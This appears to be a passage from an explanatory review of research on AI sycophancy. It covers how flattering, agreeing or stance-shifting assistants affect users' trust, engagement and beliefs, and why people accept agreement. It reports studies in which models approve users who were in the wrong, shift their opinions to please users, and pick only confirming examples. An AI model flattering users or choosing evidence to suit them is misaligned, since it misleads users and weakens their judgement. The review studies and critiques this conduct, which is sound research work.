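The assistant changed people's opinions in all three versions. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the opposite view. They also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when it had no assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues take this last shift as a sign that the model already favoured that view.

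To code the conversations for sycophancy, they gave the transcripts to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It labelled a conversation sycophantic if at least two of the following were present:

- five or more instances of enthusiastic agreement that praised the user's insight
- challenges that GPT-4o always softened, or dropped when the user resisted
- challenges worded as if they extended the user's point
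- frequent changes of subject to avoid the user's difficult arguments
- an overall effect of leaving the user's position comfortably uncontested

By this definition, an assistant can be sycophantic even while arguing against the user, if it does so gently and with plenty of praise. The label therefore depends on the assistant's manner at least as much as its position, and it applies whether or not the praise was deserved.

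Gemini found sycophancy in 98.2% of conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned position, and in about 87% of those in each of the other two versions. Frantzi and colleagues then compared people's answers to three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, using regressions of the form

Rating = *a* + *b* · (sycophantic) + adjustment for the assistant's assigned position + error

where "sycophantic" is 1 for conversations with the label and 0 for the rest. The coefficient *b* is therefore the average difference in rating between the two kinds of conversation.

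| Outcome | *b* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| How far the AI's arguments matched the person's beliefs | 2.65 | 0.42 |
| How positive the conversation left them feeling | 1.90 | 0.38 |
| How persuasive they found the conversation | 1.70 | 0.43 |
| Opinion after the conversation, adjusted for opinion before | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The first three differences are large and statistically significant. The last is close to zero, so although people in sycophantic conversations thought the conversations were more persuasive, their views did not shift further in either direction on average.

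If sycophancy strengthened whatever people already believed, it would push some towards "too far" and others towards "not far enough", and the two shifts would cancel out in that average. Frantzi and colleagues therefore tested whether the association varied with people's initial opinions, and found no significant sign that it did (*b* = −0.13, *p* = 0.154). The estimates are imprecise, though. The standard error of 0.25 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44, which is wide enough to include a shift as big as the one GPT-4o produced without an assigned position.

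The estimate is imprecise because few conversations lacked sycophancy; the percentages imply about 40 out of 452. When two groups differ greatly in size, most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller one, since the standard error of a difference is approximately *s*√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *s* is the standard deviation and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. With groups of 412 and 40, the smaller group contributes about nine-tenths of the sum under the root. An even split would have reduced the standard error by more than 40%.

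Frantzi and colleagues also report that sycophancy raised perceived agreement more when GPT-4o had an assigned position than when it had none, as if the flattery made up for the arguments. But only three conversations without an assigned position were not labeled sycophantic, so the comparison depends heavily on three people's answers.

Gemini may also have misidentified those rare conversations. Frantzi and colleagues compared its labels with a researcher's on 19 test transcripts, and 18 matched. But the researcher had judged 18 of the 19 sycophantic, so labelling every conversation sycophantic would have produced just as many matches. A second researcher judged all 19 sycophantic, including the one the first had not.

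Even with perfect labels, the association would not show that sycophancy made people feel better. Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned the assistant's position but not its sycophancy, so they describe these results as associations. A participant who already shared GPT-4o's view would have given it little to challenge, making the conversation more likely to be labelled sycophantic. That participant would also have reported that the arguments matched their beliefs, and would probably have enjoyed hearing them. The model's behaviour did depend on whether participants agreed with it. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the original reasons of 91.7% of the people who agreed and only 24.5% of those who disagreed. The rule about five instances of praise also complicates the association, because a person who talks for longer gives the assistant more occasions to praise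 them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about attention than the length of its conversations suggests. Participants had agreed to talk about a set topic in a paid study, and the average conversation was already 86% of the maximum length. GPT-4o was also instructed to "try to keep the conversation going". Before the analysis, Frantzi and colleagues removed some of the participants who had shown the least interest, including four who had said only a sentence or two.

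They also don't report how many words participants spoke, how often they said "yes", or how quickly they replied. Their main measure of users' speech compares the meaning of successive turns, and it shows that participants strayed further from the opening of the conversation than GPT-4o did. This suggests that participants brought in their own ideas, which would be consistent with paying attention, but the measure can't distinguish a new argument from a digression.

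A count of affirmatives would have been hard to interpret in any case. GPT-4o often asked leading questions that assumed a claim and invited the user to confirm it, and both human coders found some in all 19 test transcripts. A "yes" to such a question is partly a result of how the assistant asked it. The timing settings could also have affected the count. Participants could interrupt GPT-4o, and the software was set to respond to as little as 0.2 seconds of a user's voice, so a well-meant "mm-hm" may sometimes have stopped it mid-sentence. People who noticed this would have learned to keep quiet while it spoke.

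### Being heard without being agreed with

An assistant that praises a user's insight can also show that it has registered what the user said, so people may like sycophantic assistants partly because they feel heard. But an assistant can show attention without giving approval. If it told the woman with the coffee van, "So you want to be out of the office by spring, and the low running costs are what make it seem possible," it would show that it had understood her without saying whether the plan was any good. "Brilliant idea!" would approve of the plan but wouldn't show that the assistant had understood it, because the same reply could follow almost any sentence.

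Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, tested the effect of a robot's listening behaviour as it asked people nine increasingly personal questions, from whether they would like to be famous to whose death in the family would disturb them most. They analysed data from 60 people, 20 in each of three groups. For the first group, the robot only asked the questions. For the second, it also produced backchannels while the person was answering. It timed these using the person's pitch and pauses, and a language model classified the mood of the answer so that the robot could say "oh wow!" to good news and "oh no…" to bad. For the third group, the robot did all this and also used active listening after each answer, a technique from psychotherapy in which the listener restates what the speaker has said and reflects the feelings in it.

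| | Questions only | With backchannels | With backchannels and active listening | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of utterances (median) | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 | Yes |
| Facial expressiveness, 0–100 (median) | 17.2 | 43.7 | 43.1 | Yes |
| How well the robot paid attention, out of 4 (mean) | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 | Yes |
| Enjoyment of talking to it, out of 4 (mean) | 3.05 | 3.30 | 3.35 | No |
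| Closeness to the robot, out of 7 (median) | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Trust in the robot, out of 5 (median) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | No |

People who had the active-listening robot produced over twice as many utterances as those who had only the questions. They did not report feeling closer to it, trusting it more or enjoying the conversation more, and their ratings of its empathy were not significantly higher. Groups of 20 can reveal only large differences, such as the one in utterances, which may partly explain why most of the ratings did not clearly differ.

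The backchannels alone made people's faces much more expressive, but people did not rate the robot as a significantly better listener than the one that stayed silent. One participant said that the robot's comments during their answers "were awkward". An expressive face can show amusement or bewilderment as well as interest. The software's expressiveness score also counts mouth opening, so people may have scored higher partly because they were talking more.

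The evidence on self-disclosure is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Tran and colleagues had a language model grade each answer for how much it revealed of the speaker's information, thoughts and feelings. A general test found no significant difference between the three groups on any of these. A second test, which looked for a steady increase from the first group to the third, found one for information (*p* = 0.049) and for feelings (*p* = 0.046), both only just significant. People said more to the attentive robot, but it is less clear that they revealed more in each answer.

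Active listening in this experiment included affirmation. The model's instructions called for "unconditional acceptance" and "a sense of validation" as well as paraphrase, so some people may have talked more because the robot approved of them. But the robot did not have to endorse any particular opinion, and questions about a perfect day or a worst memory offered little to agree with.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, varied the timing of an assistant's replies. They used ten videos of counselling sessions to work out when good listeners pause and for how long. For example, good listeners waited two or three seconds before asking someone to clarify a vague remark, and up to 16 seconds after an account of something very painful. They then built a text chatbot designed to pause in the same way, with a status line such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly" to show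 that it had not crashed. Twenty-five people used this chatbot and another 25 used one that replied as fast as it could. Each person held two conversations of at least ten minutes, one about work and one about a relationship, playing a character from a short story.

People took significantly more turns with the chatbot that paused. They also used more emotional words and referred to themselves more often. In the conversation about work, they rated it a better listener (5.74 out of 7, against 5.05) and expressed more affective trust, meaning they thought it was kind and caring (5.45 against 4.73). Neither rating differed significantly in the conversation about a relationship. Confidence in the chatbot's competence did not differ significantly in either conversation.

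One participant asked a chatbot whether it was acceptable to check a partner's phone. The chatbot took longer than usual to reply and then corrected the participant, who found the advice more convincing than a quick answer would have been. This is only one person's account, but the participant felt that the chatbot had taken the question seriously, even though it didn't give the answer they were hoping for.

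The two chatbots differed in more than their pauses. The slower one also followed instructions about what to say in each situation, and about a third of its replies used strategies meant to make the user clarify or continue. A chatbot that asks "Can you tell me a bit more?" will naturally get more turns. Jiang and colleagues checked that the two chatbots' replies were similar in meaning overall, but that test could easily miss a few extra questions. Their questionnaire also doesn't fully separate listening from agreement, because one of its six items on listening is about whether the chatbot gave "a sense of agreement" when appropriate.

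Some participants thought the pauses meant that the chatbot had broken down, and one complained that a slow AI "didn't even put in the effort". Jiang and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in speech, where there is no status line and a three-second silence can seem like a lost connection. For voice assistants, a short "mm-hm" may be a safer way to show attention than a pause.

Together, the two experiments make it plausible that people talk more when they feel heard, whether or not the assistant agrees with them. Neither tested this directly, because neither included an attentive assistant that disagreed with the user. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about studies of sycophancy in which the agreeable assistant also paraphrases the user or asks warmer questions.

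### Four weeks of daily conversation

Each of these conversations took place in a single session. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. The engaging voice was livelier and more emotionally expressive, but the trial did not test whether agreement keeps people talking.

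The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, so returning each day was part of the task, and only time beyond the minimum could reflect a wish to continue. With all three versions, people who used the chatbot longer each day also tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But they chose how much longer to talk, so the trial can't show whether the extra conversation made them lonelier or whether lonelier people talked more.

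## The case that agreement earns trust

People may go back to an agreeable assistant because they have come to rely on it, and they needn't be vain or gullible to do so. Anyone who is usually right has good reason to trust a source that agrees with them, since a well-informed source would agree with them more often than an ignorant one.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the woman with the coffee van asks an assistant yes-or-no questions about running a small business, and her own answers to such questions are right 80% of the time. She doesn't know whether the assistant is reliable and gives the right answer 90% of the time, or is uninformative and answers at random, agreeing with her half the time. She can't check whether its answers are right, but she can see whether they match hers.

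A reliable assistant agrees with her when both of them are right and when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of agreement is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An uninformative assistant agrees with her with probability 0.50, so each agreement is 0.74/0.50 = 1.48 times as likely if the assistant is reliable. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, she multiplies her odds that the assistant is reliable by 1.48 after each agreement. If she starts with even odds, five agreements in a row bring them to 1.48⁵, or about 7.1 to 1, so she should be about 88% sure that the assistant is reliable.

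A user can soundly infer from agreement that a source is reliable only if she is as good a judge as she thinks. For a user who is right with probability *u* and a source that is right with probability *r*, the chance of agreement is ½ + 2(*u* − ½)(*r* − ½). If *u* is ½, the second term is zero, and agreement is no evidence of the source's accuracy. People who overrate their own judgement will therefore also overrate assistants that agree with them.

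Disagreement counts against the assistant by the same reasoning. A reliable assistant disagrees with her only 26% of the time, so one disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.26/0.50, or 0.52. From even odds, one agreement raises her trust to 60%, while one disagreement lowers it to 34%. This imbalance fits the ratings that Naveed and Fain collected, in which the accuracy-first assistant lost trust relative to the default but the sycophantic ones gained none.

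So far she has not considered that the assistant might agree with everything. Suppose she gives that possibility a 10% chance and divides the rest equally between the other two. The table shows what she should believe after a run of agreements, with percentages rounded.

| Agreements in a row | Reliable | Uninformative | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
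| 3 | 54% | 17% | 30% |
| 5 | 47% | 7% | 47% |
| 10 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |

Her trust peaks after three agreements and then falls. After ten, she should think the assistant is probably a flatterer, whereas a user who had never considered flattery would be 98% sure it was reliable. A little disagreement would help the assistant, because she could then rule out a source that always agrees. After four agreements and one disagreement, the chance that it was reliable would be 71%.

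Agreement therefore earns lasting trust only from people who don't suspect flattery, or who have seen the assistant disagree.

### Advice about quarrels

Suspicion would often be justified. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared replies from 11 models with answers written by people. For 3,027 general requests for advice, they measured how often replies that took a clear position explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned. The human answers approved 39% of the time. The paper puts the models' average 48% higher, which The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports as percentage points. If so, the average model approved about 87% of the time.

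They also used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. For 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful conduct, such as forging a signature, the average approval rate was 47%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. As before, the forum had blamed the writer in each. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or took the forum's side. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems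 do, and the other disapproved. When one user discussed not inviting a sibling to a family event, for example, the sycophantic version supported the decision, while the other called it unjustified and asked the user to consider the sibling's side.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic version, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, label varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live conversation (800 people) |
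|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the source's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The results of the live conversations matter most, because those participants knew the people involved and had their own view of what happened. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they steered participants towards fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing them, so the effects could differ in a serious dispute.

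People also acted on the advice to some extent. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving advice. Willingness to return, however, is only a stated intention.

The trust explanation predicts these results, but the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues report that a neutral version was hard to construct because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap in trust could therefore come from disapproval lowering trust, and in the worked example a first disagreement lowers it more than a first agreement raises it.

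The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how far people thought they were in the right or to their willingness to make amends. Among the other ratings, it affected only trust in the source's integrity. Approval raised that trust less when the tone was warm, although the confidence interval for this result barely excludes zero.

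In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though a model wrote every reply. People who thought the writer was human trusted the writer's competence 0.56 points more and integrity 1.09 points more, and were 0.67 points more willing to return. But the label had no significant effect on how much the reply changed their view of the quarrel.

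If people give weight to approval because they trust its source, approval from a more trusted source should persuade them more. But an extra point of trust in the writer's integrity made no detectable difference, which suggests that much of the persuasion came from something other than trust. People may have been ready to hear that they were right.

In a more favourable result from the same experiment, the adviser's approval had a stronger effect on people who saw it as more objective, both on how right they felt and on how unwilling they became to make amends. Cheng and colleagues did not control how objective the adviser seemed, so this is a correlation. However, participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In terms of the worked example, they gave little weight to the possibility that the model agreed with everyone.

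Each participant saw only one reply or one conversation, and nobody saw what the model would have told the other person in the quarrel. Participants who heard only that they were right therefore had little opportunity to find out whether the model was fair or would have favoured whoever was speaking.

Cheng and colleagues had expected trust to rise for a different reason, which was that validation is rewarding and the reward may turn into trust. They cited research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer after receiving favourable outcomes. On this view, people trust the assistant because they liked its answer. The higher trust ratings would look the same under either explanation.

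### Flattery and a shifting stance

A user who notices an assistant changing its position to suit them has good reason to be suspicious. To test whether flattery makes people more suspicious, Sun and Wang had 224 people each discuss driverless cars with one of four assistants for about six minutes. All four assistants opened with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. After that, each had a different combination of stance (shifting or balanced) and demeanour (complimentary or neutral).

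Assistants that shifted to the user's opinion irritated people less than those that stayed balanced. Sun and Wang measured "reactance", psychologists' term for resistance to feeling pushed, with questions about annoyance and about looking for flaws in what the assistant wrote. Scores averaged 2.09 with the shifting assistants and 2.75 with the balanced ones. Compliments made no significant difference to reactance.

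People with lower reactance also rated the assistant as more competent and were more willing to use it again. Sun and Wang conclude that lower reactance partly explains the effect of agreement on all three of their trust measures. Their figures support this for competence and future use, but not for emotional trust (the sense that the assistant cares), where the confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.04) includes zero.

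Compliments seemed to increase trust by strengthening social presence, the sense of being in someone's company. People rated social presence at 4.10 out of 7 with the complimentary assistants and 3.56 with the neutral ones, and those who felt it more strongly trusted the assistant more on all three measures. Sun and Wang randomly assigned the assistants but not people's irritation or social presence, so they can't be sure that these feelings caused the differences in trust.

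Neither route depends on the reasoning in the worked example, where a person infers from an assistant's answers that it knows a lot about cars. In these routes, the person trusts the assistant because it didn't annoy them or because it felt like company. Agreement may therefore raise trust, but for different reasons than the simple trust explanation gives.

Sun and Wang also asked how authentic the assistant seemed, including whether it was pretending in order to please its users. The averages, out of 7, were as follows.

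| | Stance shifts towards the user's | Stance stays balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary demeanour | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral demeanour | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found an assistant with a neutral manner more authentic when it shifted toward their view, but found a complimentary one less authentic when it did so. Perceived authenticity was associated with trust, so Sun and Wang conclude that flattery combined with a shifting stance lowers trust.

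They suggest that people accept one friendly sign at face value but look for a motive when several appear together. In the worked example, if compliments led the woman with the coffee van to start with a 30% chance that the assistant was a flatterer, and she divided the rest equally as before, five agreements would leave her only 20% sure that it was reliable, instead of 47%.

Twenty-six people whose assistant complimented them and shifted its opinion towards theirs made sceptical comments, which is nearly half of that group if the four groups were equal in size. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. A man whose assistant shifted without compliments noticed it agreeing with him but put this down to his good points, although it had been instructed to agree. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun explains that people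 often recognise excessive flattery, but a shift of opinion is much harder to detect when the tone is neutral.

These averages support only a tentative conclusion. The interaction between stance and demeanour only just reached significance (p = 0.033), and it explains about 2% of the variation in authenticity that other factors leave unexplained. It is also smaller than the medium-sized effect that Sun and Wang designed the study to detect. Participants barely noticed the difference in demeanour, rating the complimentary assistants 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81. The conclusion about trust also depends on authenticity as an intermediate step, so it is less secure than a direct difference in trust between the four assistants would be.

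Still, the result is consistent with the one effect of tone on trust that Cheng and colleagues found, which was that people trusted the source's integrity less when its approval was warm. Both studies suggest that people trust agreement more when it looks like an independent judgement. Some users recognise the flattery and keep using the AI, so distrust does not always make people leave.

Compliments did not do this damage when the assistant kept presenting both sides. Thirteen participants said they liked it when the assistant acknowledged their viewpoint and then offered others. The woman with the coffee van might find an assistant both pleasant and credible if it praised her costings but still warned her about winter trade.

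### Kinder voice assistants for older people

In the next experiments, the assistants differed only in how kindly they spoke. In *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 illustrated scenes in which a fictional voice assistant called Robin gave a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. Robin was highly agreeable, in the psychologists' sense of the word, for half of the participants and disagreeable for the other half.

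When it was time to take out the rubbish, for example, the agreeable version said that "now might be a helpful time to nudge you". The disagreeable one pointed out that the rubbish had piled up before and that skipping it today "would just repeat that mess". The listener had not expressed an opinion for Robin to agree with in either case.

| Median rating | Disagreeable | Agreeable | Significant difference? |
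|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Reliance, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Intention to adopt, out of 7 | 5.25 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Likeability, out of 5 | 3.40 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Empathy, out of 100 | 38.2 | 59.3 | Yes |
| Intelligence | – | – | No |

Kindness made people more willing to trust and rely on Robin, but it didn't make Robin seem any smarter. This is hard to explain if people rely on an assistant only because they think it knows more. Trust also includes believing that someone means well, and a considerate reminder is reasonable evidence of that, at least when it comes from a person.

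In the emergency scenes, the agreeable Robin still scored higher on empathy, likeability and intention to adopt, but no longer on trust, reliance or satisfaction with its explanations. Mathur and colleagues suggest that clarity matters more than warmth when the risk is high. That is plausible, but a significant difference in routine scenes and none in emergencies doesn't prove that the difference shrank. With 35 people in each group, an effect of the same size could easily be significant in one setting and not in the other.

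*The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports a larger version of the study, with 140 people in four groups of 35, two for agreeableness and two for extraversion. The two papers almost certainly share data, so the larger one should not count as an independent replication. Both use Robin, the same scenes and agreeableness groups of the same size, and the questionnaire consistency figures in an early version of the larger paper match the smaller paper's to three decimal places.

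Just over half of the answers about Robin's intelligence were at the top of the scale, which left little room for agreeableness to raise them. A further test ruled out a difference in these ratings of half a standard deviation or more between the two agreeableness groups, but not a smaller one. Agreeableness did affect ratings of empathy more than ratings of intelligence, so the contrast between the two is not just that one result was statistically significant and the other was not.

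People rated Robin more intelligent, and trusted it slightly more, when it explained itself with better evidence, referring to sensors in the home rather than past conversations. The gains were small, 0.17 points for intelligence and 0.10 for trust, but they show that listeners attended to the evidence behind what Robin said as well as to its manners.

Both papers compare kindness with rudeness. Participants described the disagreeable Robin as judgmental and complained of "unnecessary digs", so the gap in trust may reflect a dislike of being scolded more than a liking for warmth. In the smaller study, more agreeable participants trusted the disagreeable version less, but their agreeableness made no significant difference to their ratings of the kind one.

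### Confidence without new evidence

People usually stop trusting a bad adviser when events prove the advice wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how an agreeable assistant could keep even a perfectly logical user from discovering the error. It could do this without lying, just by choosing examples that fit what the user already believes.

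Suppose the woman with the coffee van thinks there is an even chance that her town suits a van. In a suitable town, 80% of vans like hers thrive, and in an unsuitable one, 40% do. She tells the assistant that she thinks her town is suitable, and it describes ten local vans, eight of which are thriving. Each success is twice as likely in a suitable town as in an unsuitable one (0.8/0.4), and each failure is a third as likely (0.2/0.6). The evidence multiplies her odds by 2⁸ × (1/3)², or about 28, so she is now 97% sure that her town is suitable.

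If the assistant picked the ten vans at random, her confidence is justified, because in an unsuitable town she would probably have heard of about four successes and six failures, and her confidence would have dropped to about 2%. But a sycophantic assistant chooses examples as if her guess were true, so she will hear of about eight successes in ten and be 97% sure whether or not the town is suitable.

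Someone who started with the opposite guess would hear about six failures in ten and become almost certain that vans fail there. Batista and Griffiths prove that these movements cancel out across a population of such users. If *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ the evidence people start with and *d*₁ the example the assistant supplies, then

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The proof assumes that people choose each guess in proportion to how likely they think it is. The assistant's examples therefore appear exactly as often as people would have expected, so on average they learn nothing from them. Individuals become more certain, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

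In this argument, the user's only mistake is to assume that the assistant chose its examples without regard to her opinion. She isn't looking for flattery or avoiding bad news. Checking an example wouldn't reveal the problem, because the vans it describes are real and thriving. If anything, a successful check would give her another reason to trust the assistant.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by giving 557 people a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule, which in this version was that all three numbers must be even. Most people's first guesses in such puzzles are too narrow, such as "numbers going up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them further sequences.

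| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A participant who guessed "going up by two" might get 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot that fitted its sequences to the guess. That sequence obeys the true rule, but it can't show that the guess is too narrow. People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, which had no instructions to flatter them. With a fifth version, told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, slightly more than with the default. In this task, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than compliments.

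One of Batista and Griffiths's main predictions was that people would find the rule more often when the chatbot contradicted their guesses than when it confirmed them, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not significant. The effect on confidence was much clearer. Among people who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot became 10.5 points more confident on average, while those with the contradicting one became 15.8 points less confident.

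The default chatbot did much worse here than the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, which reduced people's errors, probably by raising points against their initial leaning. In a number puzzle, a chatbot can offer little except examples, so when they all fit the user's guess, the user learns nothing else. Advice about a coffee van probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

The experiment measured people's confidence in their guesses, not their trust in the chatbot, so it supports only part of the trust explanation. Its missing responses offer a hint about engagement: 16.1% of the people who received random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Some may have lost patience with a chatbot that kept undermining their guesses. Others may have given up because they found the puzzle harder than they had expected,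 which people with the confirming chatbot had no way of discovering.

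## The case that social pressure keeps people agreeing

People often go along with somebody whose judgement they don't trust. A customer tells the hairdresser that the cut is lovely, then goes home and washes out the styling. According to the social pressure explanation, people treat assistants much the same way, saying "right" and waiting for a suitable moment to end the conversation.

### Manners applied to machines

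Researchers call the underlying theory "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrated it with their own book. If one of them rang to ask how you liked the book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be less kind to anyone else who asked. They claimed that people show the same courtesy to a computer that asks about its own performance.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this behaviour mindless, meaning that people apply social rules to a machine without considering whether the rules make sense there. Politeness and reciprocity are so well practised that people follow them without deciding to. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, summarises an evolutionary argument for the theory. According to this argument, our ancestors met rich social behaviour only in living creatures, mostly other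 people, so they evolved quick reactions to social cues and did not need different ones for machines.

Under this theory, people can feel social pressure from an assistant without believing it has feelings. Someone who says "of course it doesn't mind" may still hesitate to interrupt it. Researchers therefore have to observe what people do, because asking them whether they are polite to machines can't settle whether the theory is right.

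Users may protect an assistant's face, just as assistants can be too careful of a user's face. Telling a speaker that they are wrong threatens their face, or self-image. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* lists ways to soften such a threat, drawn from the linguists Brown and Levinson, including agreeing, being friendly, avoiding conflict and speaking indirectly. An assistant has no self-image to protect, but a person who softens disagreements by habit may not think of that.

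Reciprocity, the rule that people should help those who help them, adds to the pressure. Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the coffee van that her timing sounds good, then claims that councils rarely refuse a pitch, which she knows is false. If it had criticised her first, she might have corrected it at once. After the compliment, a correction feels ungracious, so she says "mm, right" and lets it continue. People already tend to delay and soften disagreement in ordinary talk, and a recent compliment gives them another reason to do so.

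If this is right, a user could often say yes and talk for a long time without trusting the assistant, agreeing with it or enjoying the conversation. That would fit Frantzi and colleagues' study of spoken conversations, in which sycophancy was associated with a better experience but no greater change of opinion.

### The founding experiments

In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney tested the telephone example on computers, using an experiment Nass's team had first reported in 1994. Thirty Stanford students each worked with a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave a 12-question test. The program marked the same eight answers correct for everyone and praised the computer's teaching, so that the polite response to any question about the teaching would clearly be favourable.

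The students then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten did this on the computer they had worked with, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less from student to student, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

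The same researchers would read both sets of answers, so a wish to please them should have raised the ratings equally on both computers. The designers also removed most social cues from the program, which had no voice or face and called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

But each group had only ten students. The reported difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment, and statistically significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate the true effect.

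In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattered participants knew that the praise had no connection with how well they were doing. They still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more highly of the computer than people who received generic feedback. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

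Praise that a person knows is empty isn't evidence of anything, so the simple trust explanation can't account for this result. Politeness might explain it, if people felt obliged to be nice about a computer that had been nice to them. It is equally possible that they just liked the compliments.

Another experiment measured behaviour. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 76 people search for information with a computer that was either very helpful or not much use. Participants could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen for as long as they liked. On average, people who had received good help made 11.0 comparisons in 104 seconds for the computer that had helped them, and 5.9 in 60 seconds for an identical computer that had not. After poor help, people made more mistakes when they worked for the same computer than for a different one.

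Here a social rule does seem to have kept people at a machine for longer, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The paper gives a *t* statistic of 14.60 for the number of comparisons, which, with 19 people in each group, would put the groups nearly five standard deviations apart. The figure may be an *F* statistic, which for two groups is the square of *t*. The gap would then be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still large but easier to believe. The computer had also helped these people, so the finding extends to agreement only if people count being agreed with as a favour.

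### Politeness thirty years later

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with the original scripts and 132 participants, leaving out the paper questionnaire.

| | Original students | Heyselaar's participants |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Typical spread of answers, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
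| Typical spread of answers, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The politeness effect no longer appeared. With this many people, the 95% confidence interval excludes any difference much larger than a third of a standard deviation, so a small effect could remain, but not one close to the original in size.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. The Stanford students used computers every day, mostly for email and word processing, but a computer that seemed to converse was new to them. If Heyselaar is right, people will eventually stop being polite to chatbots too.

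An early experiment with handheld computers counts against it. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reports that 25 people who had never used one before made fewer favourable comments and more unfavourable ones when the device was present, so they were not polite to a machine that was new to them. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch adapted the experiment by Nass and colleagues to robots and also found no support for the politeness effect. People may have changed since the 1990s, or the effect may always have been weaker or less dependable than results from 20 students suggested.

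Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data. If so, participants may have been polite on both machines because they thought what they typed on the second would reach the first. Both of her averages are closer to the original "polite" figure of 5.6 than to the frank 4.5, but this is only a hint, since the two groups of students were studied 30 years apart and on opposite sides of an ocean.

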